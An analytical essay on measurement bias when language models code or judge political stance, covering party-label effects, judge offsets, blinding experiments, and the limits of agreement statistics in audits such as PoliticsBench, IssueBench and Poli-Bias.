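If a positive stance on immigration counts as left, the Green label moves the net lean of identical statements by 13.9 + 10.9, or about +25 percentage points, and the FPÖ label moves it by −33. A researcher using these coders to compare the two parties would find them 58 points further apart than their words justify. In a collection with equal numbers of Green and FPÖ statements, however, the two effects would nearly cancel and shift the overall net lean by only −4 points.

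Repeating the task didn't help, because the models mostly gave the same answer each time. Instructions didn't help much either. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the models not to take the party into account, the party labels still had similar effects, and the positive effect of the Green and SPÖ labels grew. It also grew when they asked the models to answer as an average citizen or as a citizen with little information.

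The party label also affected how well GPT-4o agreed with the human coders. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.68 on statements with the SPÖ label but 0.37 on those with the FPÖ label. A researcher who validated GPT-4o only on statements with the SPÖ label would have overestimated its agreement with human coders on the rest.

The effect may be confined to subjects on which the parties have well-known positions. Vallejo Vera and Driggers added the same party labels to 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive subjects, and found no systematic difference between parties. With any party label, GPT-3.5 rated the statements as more negative and GPT-4o rated them as less negative. The lack of a difference between parties fits their explanation that models associate a party with the positions it usually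 takes. But the Austrian dataset was built for coding sentiment, not stance on immigration, so the change of task could also have contributed.

### Using a label as context or instead of the text

Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that a party label can make coding more accurate. They give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be a promise of help from one party and a threat of deportation from another. A coder that ignored the speaker would have to guess or answer "neutral".

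A coder could also rely on the label instead of reading the statement. To tell these two uses of the label apart, a researcher needs both clear and unclear statements. The table below uses two invented coders and three sentences translated from the manifestos.

| Statement | Coder A, Greens | Coder A, FPÖ | Coder B, Greens | Coder B, FPÖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anyone who lives in Austria lawfully should also be allowed to work." | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |
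| "Immigration will be clearly regulated." | Positive | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| "The special rights of Turkish citizens must be abolished immediately." | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative |

Coder A uses the speaker's party only to settle the unclear sentence, while Coder B ignores what the sentences say and goes by party every time. Both give the same answer on the unclear sentence, so nobody could tell them apart from that sentence alone.

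The four models behaved more like coder A. Statements they labeled neutral without a party were the most likely to change when a party was named. When the SPÖ was named, GPT-4o changed 18 percent of its labels from neutral to positive and none from neutral to negative. Human labels shifted about equally often in both directions, but part of that is ordinary disagreement between people, since each person saw only one version of a statement. The two OpenAI models also showed signs of coder B. They were more likely than people to change a label from positive to neutral when the FPÖ was named, which suggests that the party partly outweighed the words.

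However, resembling coder A doesn't prove that a coder uses context carefully. Suppose a party label shifts a coder's hidden score by the same amount for every statement that carries it. Many unclear statements would get a different code because they lie near a cut-off, while most clear statements would keep theirs. Human coders may work this way. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer sorted the statements into clearly negative, ambiguous and clearly positive ones and estimated the party label's effect on each group with a similar regression. On its hidden scale, the gap between the Green and FPÖ labels was 1.42 for clearly negative statements, 0.90 for ambiguous ones and 1.32 for clearly positive ones. The label's effect did not differ significantly between the groups. Their abstract suggests that coders fall back on party labels when a statement is ambiguous, but the labels may affect how coders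 read clear statements about as much, while changing fewer of the codes they assign.

Randomly assigned party names can measure how strongly a coder reacts to the speaker, but not how often that reaction causes a mistake in a real collection of manifestos, where the party names are true. Most of the names in the experiment were false. A direct test would keep the real parties and check whether naming them brings the coder's labels closer to what the parties meant.

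A coder may guess the party's position correctly and still not answer the research question. One of the manifesto sentences, "We Freedomites support the successful integration of foreigners already living in Austria", does name the FPÖ. A historian who wants to know what the party intended may want the coder to use everything it knows about the FPÖ, but a researcher who wants to know whether the party softened its language needs the stance of the sentence itself. If the coder codes the sentence as less supportive because the FPÖ wrote it, the study could miss that softening.

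### Dialect and text complexity

*Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs’ Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, by Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, tests whether a text's dialect and complexity, which can reveal something about an unnamed author, change the stance that a model assigns. The prompt contained no labeled examples ("zero-shot") and asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5-large to answer "favor" or "against".

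To study dialect, the researchers used P-Stance, the collection of tweets about Sanders, Biden and Trump. An automatic classifier sorted the tweets into African American English and standard American English. They treated dialect as a linguistic marker, since not all African Americans use African American English and some other people do.

For complexity, they used 4,901 posts from a debating website, about abortion, gay rights, marijuana and Barack Obama, and a set of tweets about Trump and Biden. They scored each text with the Flesch formula:

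score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Short sentences and short words give a high score. Texts scoring 80 or above counted as easy, those from 60 to 80 as medium, those from 30 to 60 as difficult, and those below 30 as very difficult.

Their main measure, equal opportunity, is recall on the texts in a group minus recall on the other texts. They calculated this difference separately for texts that favor a target and texts that oppose it.

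The largest effects concerned complexity:

| Target | Main pattern |
|---|---|
| Marijuana | Most models missed opposition more often in easy texts, with a gap of up to −0.4 for Mistral. |
| Obama | Mistral, FLAN and GPT-3.5 tended to read complex texts as favorable. Falcon did the reverse. |
| Biden | All five models were less likely to find opposition in very difficult texts, especially FLAN and GPT-3.5. |
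| Gay rights | GPT-3.5 and Llama tended to read complex texts as opposed. |
| Abortion | The gaps were close to zero. |

The gap of −0.4 is big but is based on few posts. Only 626 posts were about marijuana, and 29 percent of those opposed it. If easy posts were as common among those opposing posts as in the whole dataset, only about 20 of them were easy. Chance alone would seldom produce so big a gap, even in a group that small, but the largest of many gaps is likely to be an overestimate.

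The evidence on dialect is much weaker than the abstract suggests. The association between African American English and opposition to Trump appeared only in FLAN and was small. In their results, Dubreuil and colleagues describe "very little bias" on this point. The average absolute dialect gap ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 to 0.09 for Mistral. With only 339 tweets in African American English, spread over three politicians and two stances, chance alone would produce an average of roughly 0.05. The researchers averaged over 1,000 random samples, but this couldn't reduce the uncertainty because the samples all drew on the same 339 tweets.

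The gaps may also not come from stereotypes, because the experiment compared different posts rather than two versions of the same post. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to rewrite each post at another reading level or in another dialect and check that its stance stayed the same.

Llama gave an answer other than "favor" or "against" for 61 percent of the P-Stance tweets, and Mistral did so for 66 percent of the tweets in the complexity test. The F1 scores exclude these answers, so they overstate how well both models did the task.

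### Judges that know who wrote an answer

In an audit of chatbots, the judge often receives information about who wrote each answer, such as the model's name in a filename or an instruction like "answer as a conservative voter". If this information affects the judge the way party labels affected the four models, an auditor would conclude that a persona changes a chatbot's politics even when the chatbot ignored the persona and gave the same answer every time.

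Nobody seems to have run this exact test on stance labels for chatbot answers, but several experiments have shown that judges react to a stated author in related tasks. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely with one another when they didn't know the source. All four gave lower agreement scores when a statement was attributed to a Chinese person, and the drop was largest for DeepSeek's model, which was made in China. Park and Kim (2025) tested a task close to stance coding and found that a news outlet's name pulled a model's rating of an unchanged article toward the outlet's known leaning (cited in Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026, *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*).

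Attributing a text to a particular language model can also change how it is judged. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compared one another's texts. In one comparison, Claude's share of the preferences fell from 60 to 18 percent when its texts carried Gemini's name. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the stated author changed the scores of identical research proposals, while the real author made no significant difference. Both experiments measured quality or preference, so they can't show how much naming a model would change a stance label.

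The effect of the speaker's name can also depend on the persona a judge is given. Yeste and colleagues had one model play simulated citizens and showed them 1,075 posts by Spanish party leaders, with either no author or one of three leaders' names. On a scale from −1 to +1, support for the same post fell by 0.10 when it carried the name of the Socialist Pedro Sánchez, by 0.10 for the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo and by 0.19 for Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party Vox. The drop was smallest for Sánchez among left-wing personas and for Feijóo among right-wing ones. The study measured the personas' own support for a post, not their judgment of what it says, but the result is still a reason not to give a judge a political persona when its task is only to record someone else's stance.

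Auditors should therefore remove model names, persona instructions and informative filenames before giving an answer to the judge, unless the answer makes no sense without them. The judge usually needs the question, since "Yes, definitely" has no stance on its own, but auditors can provide the question without the persona. When the meaning depends on who wrote the answer, auditors can code the answers with and without that information and report how many labels change.

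Removing the author's name doesn't always hide who is speaking. An answer that begins "As a conservative" still identifies its persona, and deleting those words may delete part of the stance. Yeste and colleagues replaced the leaders' names with placeholders, but a simple keyword rule still flagged 46 percent of the posts as implausible under at least one of the three names. Leaving out the author can also affect scores. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), judges slightly preferred texts whose filenames credited a person to those credited to a language model, but often scored texts without an informative filename below both. An auditor who hides the author should do so for every answer, because hiding it for only some would create a new difference between the groups.

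## Judges given left-leaning, balanced and right-leaning answers

One way to look for a judge's offset is to have it score an answer that takes no side. *PoliticsBench*, which tests chatbots through political role-play, includes a small experiment of this kind. It puts each chatbot through 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over surveillance cameras, and judges score the replies from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The judges were Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, all since replaced by newer models. To check them, the researchers had all three score three control answers:

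| Control answer | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly left-leaning | +50.1 | 7.8 |
| Balanced | +15.5 | 1.6 |
| Clearly right-leaning | −62.3 | 10.6 |

The judges easily told left-leaning answers from right-leaning ones, but they rated the balanced answer as left-leaning. If they rate every balanced answer this way, a chatbot with no political leaning would score +15.5.

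### Subtracting the offset

The next table shows the benchmark's results for eight chatbots, as published and with two possible corrections. The first correction subtracts the balanced answer's 15.5 points. The second assumes that the left and right control answers are equally extreme, which puts the true zero halfway between their scores, at (50.1 − 62.3) / 2 = −6.1.

| Chatbot | Published score | Zero at +15.5 | Zero at −6.1 |
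|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +38.6 | +23.1 | +44.7 |
| DeepSeek | +37.3 | +21.8 | +43.4 |
| GPT | +29.1 | +13.6 | +35.2 |
| Gemini | +28.4 | +12.9 | +34.5 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | +26.1 | +10.6 | +32.2 |
| Qwen, base | +25.7 | +10.2 | +31.8 |
| Claude | +24.8 | +9.3 | +30.9 |
| Grok | −7.8 | −23.3 | −1.7 |

Subtracting 15.5 lowers the average score of the seven left-leaning chatbots from 30.0 to 14.5. All seven would still differ significantly from zero, given how much their scores vary between scenarios. Grok's published score is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.27), but its adjusted score of −23.3 would be.

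Grok's score is also uncertain because *PoliticsBench* reports it inconsistently. The text gives −22.7 in one sentence and −7.81 in the next, and the table gives −7.81. The text also gives a range of 19 to 39 for the other seven chatbots, but their lowest score in the table is 24.8.

### Why the correction is only illustrative

There was only one control answer of each kind. The small standard deviation for the balanced answer presumably measures how much the judges differed, so it doesn't show how much the score would vary across other balanced answers.

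The two corrections also move the scores in opposite directions. *PoliticsBench* interprets the control scores as a left-skewed center combined with a strong penalty for right-wing answers. But the right-wing control answer may have been more extreme than the left-wing one. If the judges do stretch one half of the scale, subtracting a constant can't correct that distortion.

The balanced answer may itself lean left. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate opinions are political positions too. An answer halfway between the two American parties would look left-wing or right-wing in many other countries.

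The scoring method could also produce a positive score without any political sympathy on the judges' part. The judges don't place an answer on the left-right scale directly. They grade how strongly it shows ten traits, each from 0 to 20, and the overall score adds the five liberal traits and subtracts the five conservative ones, with a weight for each. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as liberal and "moral certainty" as conservative. A balanced answer will usually show plenty of nuance and little certainty. If it got 18 for nuanced pragmatism, 3 for moral certainty and 10 for everything else, its overall score with equal weights would be

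(18 − 10) + (10 − 3) = +15

Equal weights come close to the published results, giving Claude +24.0 instead of +24.8, though the real weights are not exactly equal. Nuanced pragmatism and moral certainty contribute 8 of those 24 points, so a chatbot could move left on this benchmark just by hedging more.

The chatbots' left lean may be partly real rather than only an artefact of the judges. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. Those raters were people, so an offset in model judges can't explain their impression. However, their ratings do not show how many of the benchmark's 25 to 39 points are real.

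### Agreement between judges with the same offset

*PoliticsBench* reports high agreement among its judges, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, and takes this as a sign that no single judge dominates the results. That is reasonable, but high agreement can't rule out an offset that all three judges share. The benchmark uses quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. For the scores x and y of two judges, it equals

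kappa = 2 × cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²]

where var is the variance of a judge's scores and cov is the covariance between the two sets. Adding 15 to every score from both judges changes none of these terms. For example, two judges whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.9 have a kappa of 0.90, with or without a shared offset of 15 points. If only one judge has the offset, kappa falls to 0.70.

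Averaging the judges' scores has the same limitation. Offsets of +20, 0 and −20 would cancel, but offsets of +17, +15 and +14 would leave an average of over 15. *PoliticsBench* chose judges whose own political answers leaned in different directions to try to balance them, but their scores for the balanced answer were apparently within about four points of one another.

### Hiding the countries from the judge

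A larger experiment on a related task gives some reason to trust model judges. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models analyze invented violations of international law. Each scenario had two versions with the countries' roles reversed. In one pair, Russia bombs an apartment building and kills Ukrainian civilians in the first version, and Ukraine does the same to Russian civilians in the second. Claude Opus 4.5 compared each model's answers to the two versions and scored how unequally they treated the countries, from 0 to 15.

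To test whether the judge's own view of the countries affected these scores, Abboud and colleagues replaced the countries' names with "Country X" and "Country Y" in 1,050 pairs of answers and concealed leaders, capitals and well-known places. The judge could then identify both countries in only about 10 percent of the pairs involving real rivals. A second judge, GLM-4.7, scored the same pairs.

| Effect of hiding the countries | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-4.7 |
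|---|---|---|
| Change in score, real rivals | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Change in score, fictional countries | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Difference, attributed to the countries' identity | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Rank correlation of the seven models, hidden and visible | 1.00 | 0.93 |

These effects are small compared with the seven models' average scores for real rivals, which ranged from 2.87 to 4.96 with Claude as judge. But they are more significant compared with some of the study's findings. For Gemma-4-31B, the model with the smallest gap, real rivals scored only 0.50 higher than the controls, which were fictional and uncontested countries.

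The choice of judge affected the scores but barely changed the rankings. On the full set of real rivals, GLM-4.7 scored every model 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude did, and the two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Mistral-Small-3.2 scored 3.78 with Claude and at least 5.30 with GLM-4.7, so an auditor who set a limit of 5 would pass or fail it depending on the judge.

Abboud and colleagues show this difference by reporting two versions of the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on numerical scores. It was 0.89 when ignoring a constant difference between judges and 0.74 when counting that difference as disagreement. Comparing the judges with people can reveal an offset that both judges share. Two annotators who scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores gave values between those of the two judges. On the randomly chosen half of those pairs, weighted kappa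 was 0.69 between Claude and the annotators and 0.81 between the two annotators.

The study also has a much better estimate of its zero point than *PoliticsBench* does. Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening line of some prompts, without swapping the countries, and had Claude compare the new answers with the old ones. The average score on scenarios with real rivals was 2.54, compared with 3.78 when the countries were swapped. Two thirds of the apparent inequality therefore did not come from the countries. Because this baseline rests on hundreds of answers, subtracting it is far safer than subtracting the score of one balanced text.

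The experiment gives less reason to trust Claude's judgments of which country the answers favored. Claude named the favored country in addition to giving the score from 0 to 15, which measures only how unequal the treatment is. When the country names were hidden, the share of pairs judged to favor a given country moved toward one half for 11 of 24 countries. Israel's share fell from 0.78 to 0.50 and that of the United States from 0.79 to 0.54, while Ukraine's fell only from 0.82 to 0.72. The samples for single countries were small, and hiding names also removes knowledge that a judge could legitimately use. Still, the result suggests that a judge may measure the size of a bias more reliably than its direction, and direction matters more for stance coding because a net lean depends on it.

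### How OpenAI and Anthropic checked their graders

OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking to grade answers to about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader looked for five kinds of bias, including personal political opinions and one-sided coverage, and gave a score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). To check the grader, OpenAI wrote reference answers meant to illustrate objectivity and used them while revising the grading instructions. It doesn't report how often the grader agreed with people, or the grader's accuracy separately for left-wing and right-wing content.

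Even the reference answers scored above zero. OpenAI attributes this to a strict rubric, which may be right, but it is the same kind of problem as the +15.5 in *PoliticsBench*. Average scores were low (the highest was 0.138, for the older model o3), so even a small offset could make up much of a model's score. OpenAI also found that charged liberal prompts led to more bias than charged conservative ones. Without the reference answers' scores for each slant, readers can't tell how much of that difference comes from the grader.

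Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for help with opposing positions, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful. It rated 94 percent of its own pairs as even-handed, compared with 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4.

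On a subsample, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed with one another on only 85 percent. Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people, but models can agree with one another and still be wrong. The announcement gives no figure for agreement between models and people.

The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because most pairs were even-handed and two graders would often agree by chance. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description published with the code, reports that Sonnet 4.5's kappa was 0.76 with Opus 4.1 and 0.55 with GPT-5. With 92 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.55 implies chance agreement of about 82 percent. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the two companies' graders differed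 most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer only said that the issue was complex, while Claude looked for comparable substance in both.

None of these checks separates results by political side. The data to do so exist, because Anthropic's grader chose between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful", but the published score counts only the third option. If 6 percent of a model's pairs are uneven, all of them might favor the left, or half might favor each side. The refusal rate also averages both answers in a pair, so Sonnet 4.5's 3 percent could mean that it refused left and right prompts equally often or that it refused only one side's prompts.

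### What paired prompts control

Pairing holds the topic and type of task constant, so an uneven mix of topics can't create a difference between the sides. It also removes any grading error that affects both answers equally, such as overrating long answers when the two are the same length.

A grader's errors differ by side if it finds left-wing arguments more persuasive than equally good right-wing ones. On a five-point scale, a 0.3-point preference for left-wing arguments would make an even-handed model appear to favor the left by 0.3 points, and would make a model whose right-wing essays really were 0.3 points better appear even-handed.

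Anthropic's grader compares the answers directly, but it could have the same bias toward one side's arguments. Reversing the order of the answers would show whether the grader tends to choose the first one, but it wouldn't reveal this political bias.

Pairing also doesn't guarantee that an unbiased model's two answers would be equally good. Some of Anthropic's prompts ask what research supports a position, and on some topics one side has more research to cite. A grader that marks such a pair as uneven may be describing the evidence accurately. Abboud and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the facts of each scenario the same, which also let them hide the countries without changing the legal question. A grader of political essays can't be blinded this way, because the argument it has to read reveals the side.

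## Accuracy and agreement by topic in audits of model leanings

Auditors who use a model to code chatbot answers usually check it first on a sample labeled by people. Many publish only one accuracy figure, but a few audits give enough detail for readers to work out the errors on particular labels, sides or topics.

### Equal F1 scores, unequal counts

*Only a Little to the Left* collected 88,110 answers from eleven models to 89 political statements. The researchers trained BART-Large, a small and fairly old language model, on 1,320 answers that one of them had labeled, then used it to code each answer as "agree", "disagree", "neutral" or "unrelated". They discarded answers for which its confidence was below 0.9, about a third of the data.

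The next table shows the coder's results on the test answers. They add up to 182 instead of 264, presumably because the researchers applied the same confidence limit. The last column is reconstructed from the other figures.

| Label | Answers, according to people | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answers, according to the coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 55 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 51 |
| Disagree | 39 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 44 |
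| Neutral | 46 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 41 |
| Unrelated | 42 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 46 |

The coder correctly labeled 0.89 × 55 = 49 of the agreeing answers as "agree". Its precision for that label was 0.96, so it used the label 49 / 0.96 = 51 times. Agreeing answers outnumbered disagreeing ones by 16 in the human labels but by only 7 in the coder's. The coder therefore understated net agreement by more than half, although F1 is the same for both labels.

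The coder missed six agreeing answers and labeled at least two of them, perhaps all six, "disagree". It labeled none of them neutral, since its precision on that label was 1.00, and at most four "unrelated", since it made only four wrong "unrelated" labels in all. At most one disagreeing answer became "agree". But the sample is small, and the shift of nine answers is at most about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

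The political direction of such an error depends on how the researchers keyed the statements, since agreement counts as left-wing on some and right-wing on others.

The measure in *Only a Little to the Left* protects against this by treating the two kinds of statement separately:

lean = ½ × (net agreement with right statements − net agreement with left statements)

Net agreement is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree, leaving out unrelated answers. In the test sample, the coder lowered it from 0.11 to 0.05. If the coder lowered net agreement by the same 0.06 on left and right statements, the error would not affect the measured lean. The researchers had GPT-4 write a politically opposite version of every statement, so each topic has both left and right statements.

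This protection fails if the coder misses agreement with left statements more often than agreement with right ones. The table can't show whether it does, because it combines the two sides. Even if it separated them, with about 27 agreeing answers per side, the difference in recall would have a standard error of 8 or 9 percentage points.

The key that assigns each statement to a political side can also be wrong. Two of the researchers assigned the sides independently and didn't always agree (kappa = 0.77). Each statement received 990 answers, and an error in its key would reverse the political side of every answer that took a position, however accurate the coder was.

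### Reversals and errors into neutral

IssueBench provides the best evidence that coders seldom confuse the two sides of an issue. Röttger and colleagues had models write texts about 212 issues. Their coder, Llama 3.1 70B, placed each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con" or labeled it a refusal. On 500 human-labeled texts, the coder had a macro F1 of 0.77, which rose to 0.88 when the researchers merged "only" with "mostly". It almost never mistook a "pro" text for a "con" one or the reverse.

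These scores are probably a little too high, because Röttger and colleagues tried 13 models with 8 prompts each and chose the best combination on the same 500 texts. The published prompt also contains an error. Its core example of "2", the label for "mostly pro", is a text that argues against something but briefly mentions its merits, which should be labeled "4". A model that followed this sentence would code mild opposition as support. Such reversals were so rare that the model evidently did not follow the sentence, or the error occurs only in the published version.

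Reversals are not rare for every coder. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied the documents that developers use to train models. Two models working together, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labeled each document left, neutral or right. One test used 145 documents whose side was known. None of them was neutral, so the published precision and recall are enough to reconstruct the confusion matrix:

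| Reference label | Coded left | Coded neutral | Coded right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 66 | 5 | 10 | 81 |
| Right | 2 | 5 | 57 | 64 |

The coder labeled 10 left documents as right and only 2 right documents as left. The net lean of these documents was +0.12, but it was +0.01 according to the coder's labels. The difference between the two reversal rates is about two standard errors, so the exact size of the error is uncertain. The task was also harder than in IssueBench, because a web document may touch on many subjects, whereas each IssueBench text was written in response to a request about one issue.

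In a larger test on 2,923 news articles, most misclassified left and right articles were labeled neutral. Recall was 0.59 for left articles and 0.75 for right articles. Ceron and colleagues infer that they may have underestimated the amount of left-leaning text in the training data, where they had already found 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left documents as right ones.

That inference ignores errors on neutral documents, which could matter more. In Dolma 3, the largest collection studied, the coder labeled 3.84 percent of documents as left, 2.17 percent as right and the other 94 percent as neutral. If it wrongly labeled 1 percent of the truly neutral documents as left and none as right, then in every 100,000 documents, about 940 of the 3,840 labeled left would actually be neutral. Removing them would lower the ratio of left to right from 1.77 to 1.34. The test on 145 documents can't detect this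 error because it included no neutral documents.

Miscoding pro or con texts as neutral also matters in IssueBench, because Röttger and colleagues compare models with American voters on 20 issues by subtracting the share of "con" texts from the share of "pro" texts. Macro F1 doesn't measure whether the coder miscodes more texts from one side than from the other as neutral.

Such a loss is unlikely to have produced the study's main political finding. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models were on average about 0.3 away from Democratic voters and about 0.8 away from Republican voters. Errors large enough to create that 0.5 difference would probably have lowered macro F1 well below 0.88.

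Results on single issues are less reliable. Röttger and colleagues count a model as having a clear stance on an issue when at least half of its texts receive the same label. If 55 percent of the texts on an issue are "only con" and the coder misses a tenth of those, the share falls to 49.5 percent and the issue no longer counts as one with a clear stance. Their finding that models often hedge is also vulnerable to coding errors, because the coder made most of its errors in distinguishing "only" from "mostly." When GPT-4o-mini had to write favorably about an issue, most of its texts were labeled "mostly pro" on 77 of the 212 issues.

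### Accuracy by policy issue

The IssueBench appendix gives the coder's scores for each model and prompt but not for each issue. With 500 texts and 212 issues, there were only two or three texts per issue. Estimating a recall of 0.90 to within 5 points would take about 140 texts for each stance on each issue.

Ceron and colleagues report accuracy by issue for a separate coder that labeled documents as supporting, opposing or neutral toward eight policies. Two people labeled 200 documents for the test. The researchers tried Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-mini and chose GPT-5.4-mini for the full study.

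| Policy | Kappa between the two people | Precision, GPT-5.4-mini | Recall, GPT-5.4-mini | Precision, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Liberal economic policy | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Law and order | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Expanded social welfare | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
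| Liberal society | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Ceron and colleagues write in their text that precision ranged from 85 percent on environmental protection to 69 percent on law and order, but those figures are for Qwen. The coder they actually used had its highest precision on migration, at 86 percent, and its precision on environmental protection was 79 percent.

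The ranking of the policies is uncertain because only 26 to 68 documents took a position on each one. On one policy, only 8 documents were opposed, so one more mistake among them would lower recall on the "oppose" label by 12.5 points. The low precision on law and order is a little more convincing because both models scored lowest there.

An auditor can't rely on human agreement to predict where a model will make mistakes. The two human coders agreed much less about documents on a liberal society than about those on law and order, but GPT-5.4-mini's precision was 14 points higher for those on a liberal society.

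Law and order was also the policy with the weakest stance in most of the training data and in most of the models' answers. Ceron and colleagues treat this match as further evidence that models' stances follow their training data. Coding errors could have produced part of the match, because they usually shrink a measured stance. But they wouldn't explain the weak stance in the models' answers, which the researchers measured separately with statements from voting advice websites.

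None of this shows which political side the errors favor, because each policy has one precision and one recall for all its labels.

### How pooling topics raises agreement

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether chatbots adapt their answers to a user's politics. Scripted users revealed a political identity over several messages, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. They held 7,500 conversations with six systems about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. These conversations produced 22,500 answers, plus another 5,400 on gun control from the abortion conversations.

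GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each classified every answer as taking a position, refusing to take one or stating one side as simply correct. They then scored the stance of each non-refusal from 0 to 10. They agreed in 93.9 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.885, and their stance scores had a correlation of 0.923.

Pooled figures like these can hide frequent disagreement between the judges on a single topic. A 6.1 percent disagreement rate across 22,500 answers would mean about 1,370 disputed answers. If all of these concerned climate change, which had 5,400 answers, agreement on that topic would be only 75 percent.

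Pooling inflates a correlation even more easily. Suppose that two judges make independent errors of the same typical size. The correlation between their scores is then

correlation = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of one judge's errors)

Two judges can appear to agree closely just because both can tell the topics apart. For example, every answer on one topic might deserve a 3 and every answer on another a 10, with equal numbers of answers on each. Each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1. Within each topic the true scores don't vary, so the correlation between the judges' scores is zero. Across both topics the true scores have a variance of 12.25, so the correlation is 12.25 / 13.25, or 0.92.

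Timoneda's topics differ in how much the scores vary. Every system's answers on Nazism averaged more than 9.6 for every group of users, while GPT's answers on abortion averaged between 4.8 and 8.4 depending on the user. A high correlation over all topics is therefore weak evidence that the judges can distinguish moderate from strong support on abortion. A low correlation on one topic may only mean that almost all its answers deserve the same score. The average difference between the judges' scores is more informative for such a topic.

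### Dropping disputed answers

Timoneda's main analysis leaves out answers on which the judges disagreed, which can affect the systems unevenly. On the pizza question, each system gave 150 first answers to users with an assigned identity. According to the published counts, the analysis kept all 150 of GPT's answers but only 126 of Claude's. Claude refused almost none of these questions, so the judges must have disagreed on more than 20 of its answers, or about 15 percent.

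The definitions may explain some of these disputes. Under them, a chatbot that writes "I think both sides have real merit" has taken a position, but one that describes both sides without endorsing either has refused. Many answers are close to the line between the two.

In one of the study's main findings, Claude took a position on abortion in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users (35 percent), but in only about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. The 139 answers exclude 11 that are missing from the full 150, but the difference doesn't depend on them. The share for strongly conservative users would be 32 percent if all 11 were refusals and 39 percent if all 11 took a position.

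Average stance scores are more sensitive. Suppose 60 of a system's answers clearly support legal abortion and deserve an 8, while 40 endorse a balanced view and deserve a 5. The true average is 6.8. If the researcher drops the 40 balanced answers because the judges disagree about whether they are refusals, the average rises to 8.

Timoneda also recalculated the results with each judge's labels alone, so that no answers were missing. All the findings about refusals and about adapting to users kept their direction and statistical significance. This checks the effect of the exclusions and makes it unlikely that the findings come from either judge favoring its own developer's system, which was a possible problem because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were among the six systems tested. But it can't detect an offset that both judges share.

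Timoneda compared xAI's Grok 3 with the later Grok 4.3, using GPT-5.5 as the only judge, and found that the newer version no longer accommodated liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. If Grok 4.3 phrases its support for abortion rights more cautiously than Grok 3 did, GPT-5.5's ratings might understate that support and exaggerate the change.

### What disagreement between judges can show

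When two judges give an answer different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement on 6.1 percent of answers therefore means their error rates average at least 3 percent. It sets no upper limit, because both judges may be wrong on answers where they agree.

The direction of the disagreements gives slightly more information. Suppose that two judges label 1,000 answers about a left-wing policy. On 80 answers, judge A chooses "for" and judge B chooses "neutral", and on 20 the labels are reversed. A's net lean is then 0.06 higher than B's. The difference doesn't show whether A is too generous to the left, B is too strict, or both are partly wrong. Readers can't see even this difference if an auditor publishes only the 90 percent agreement rate.

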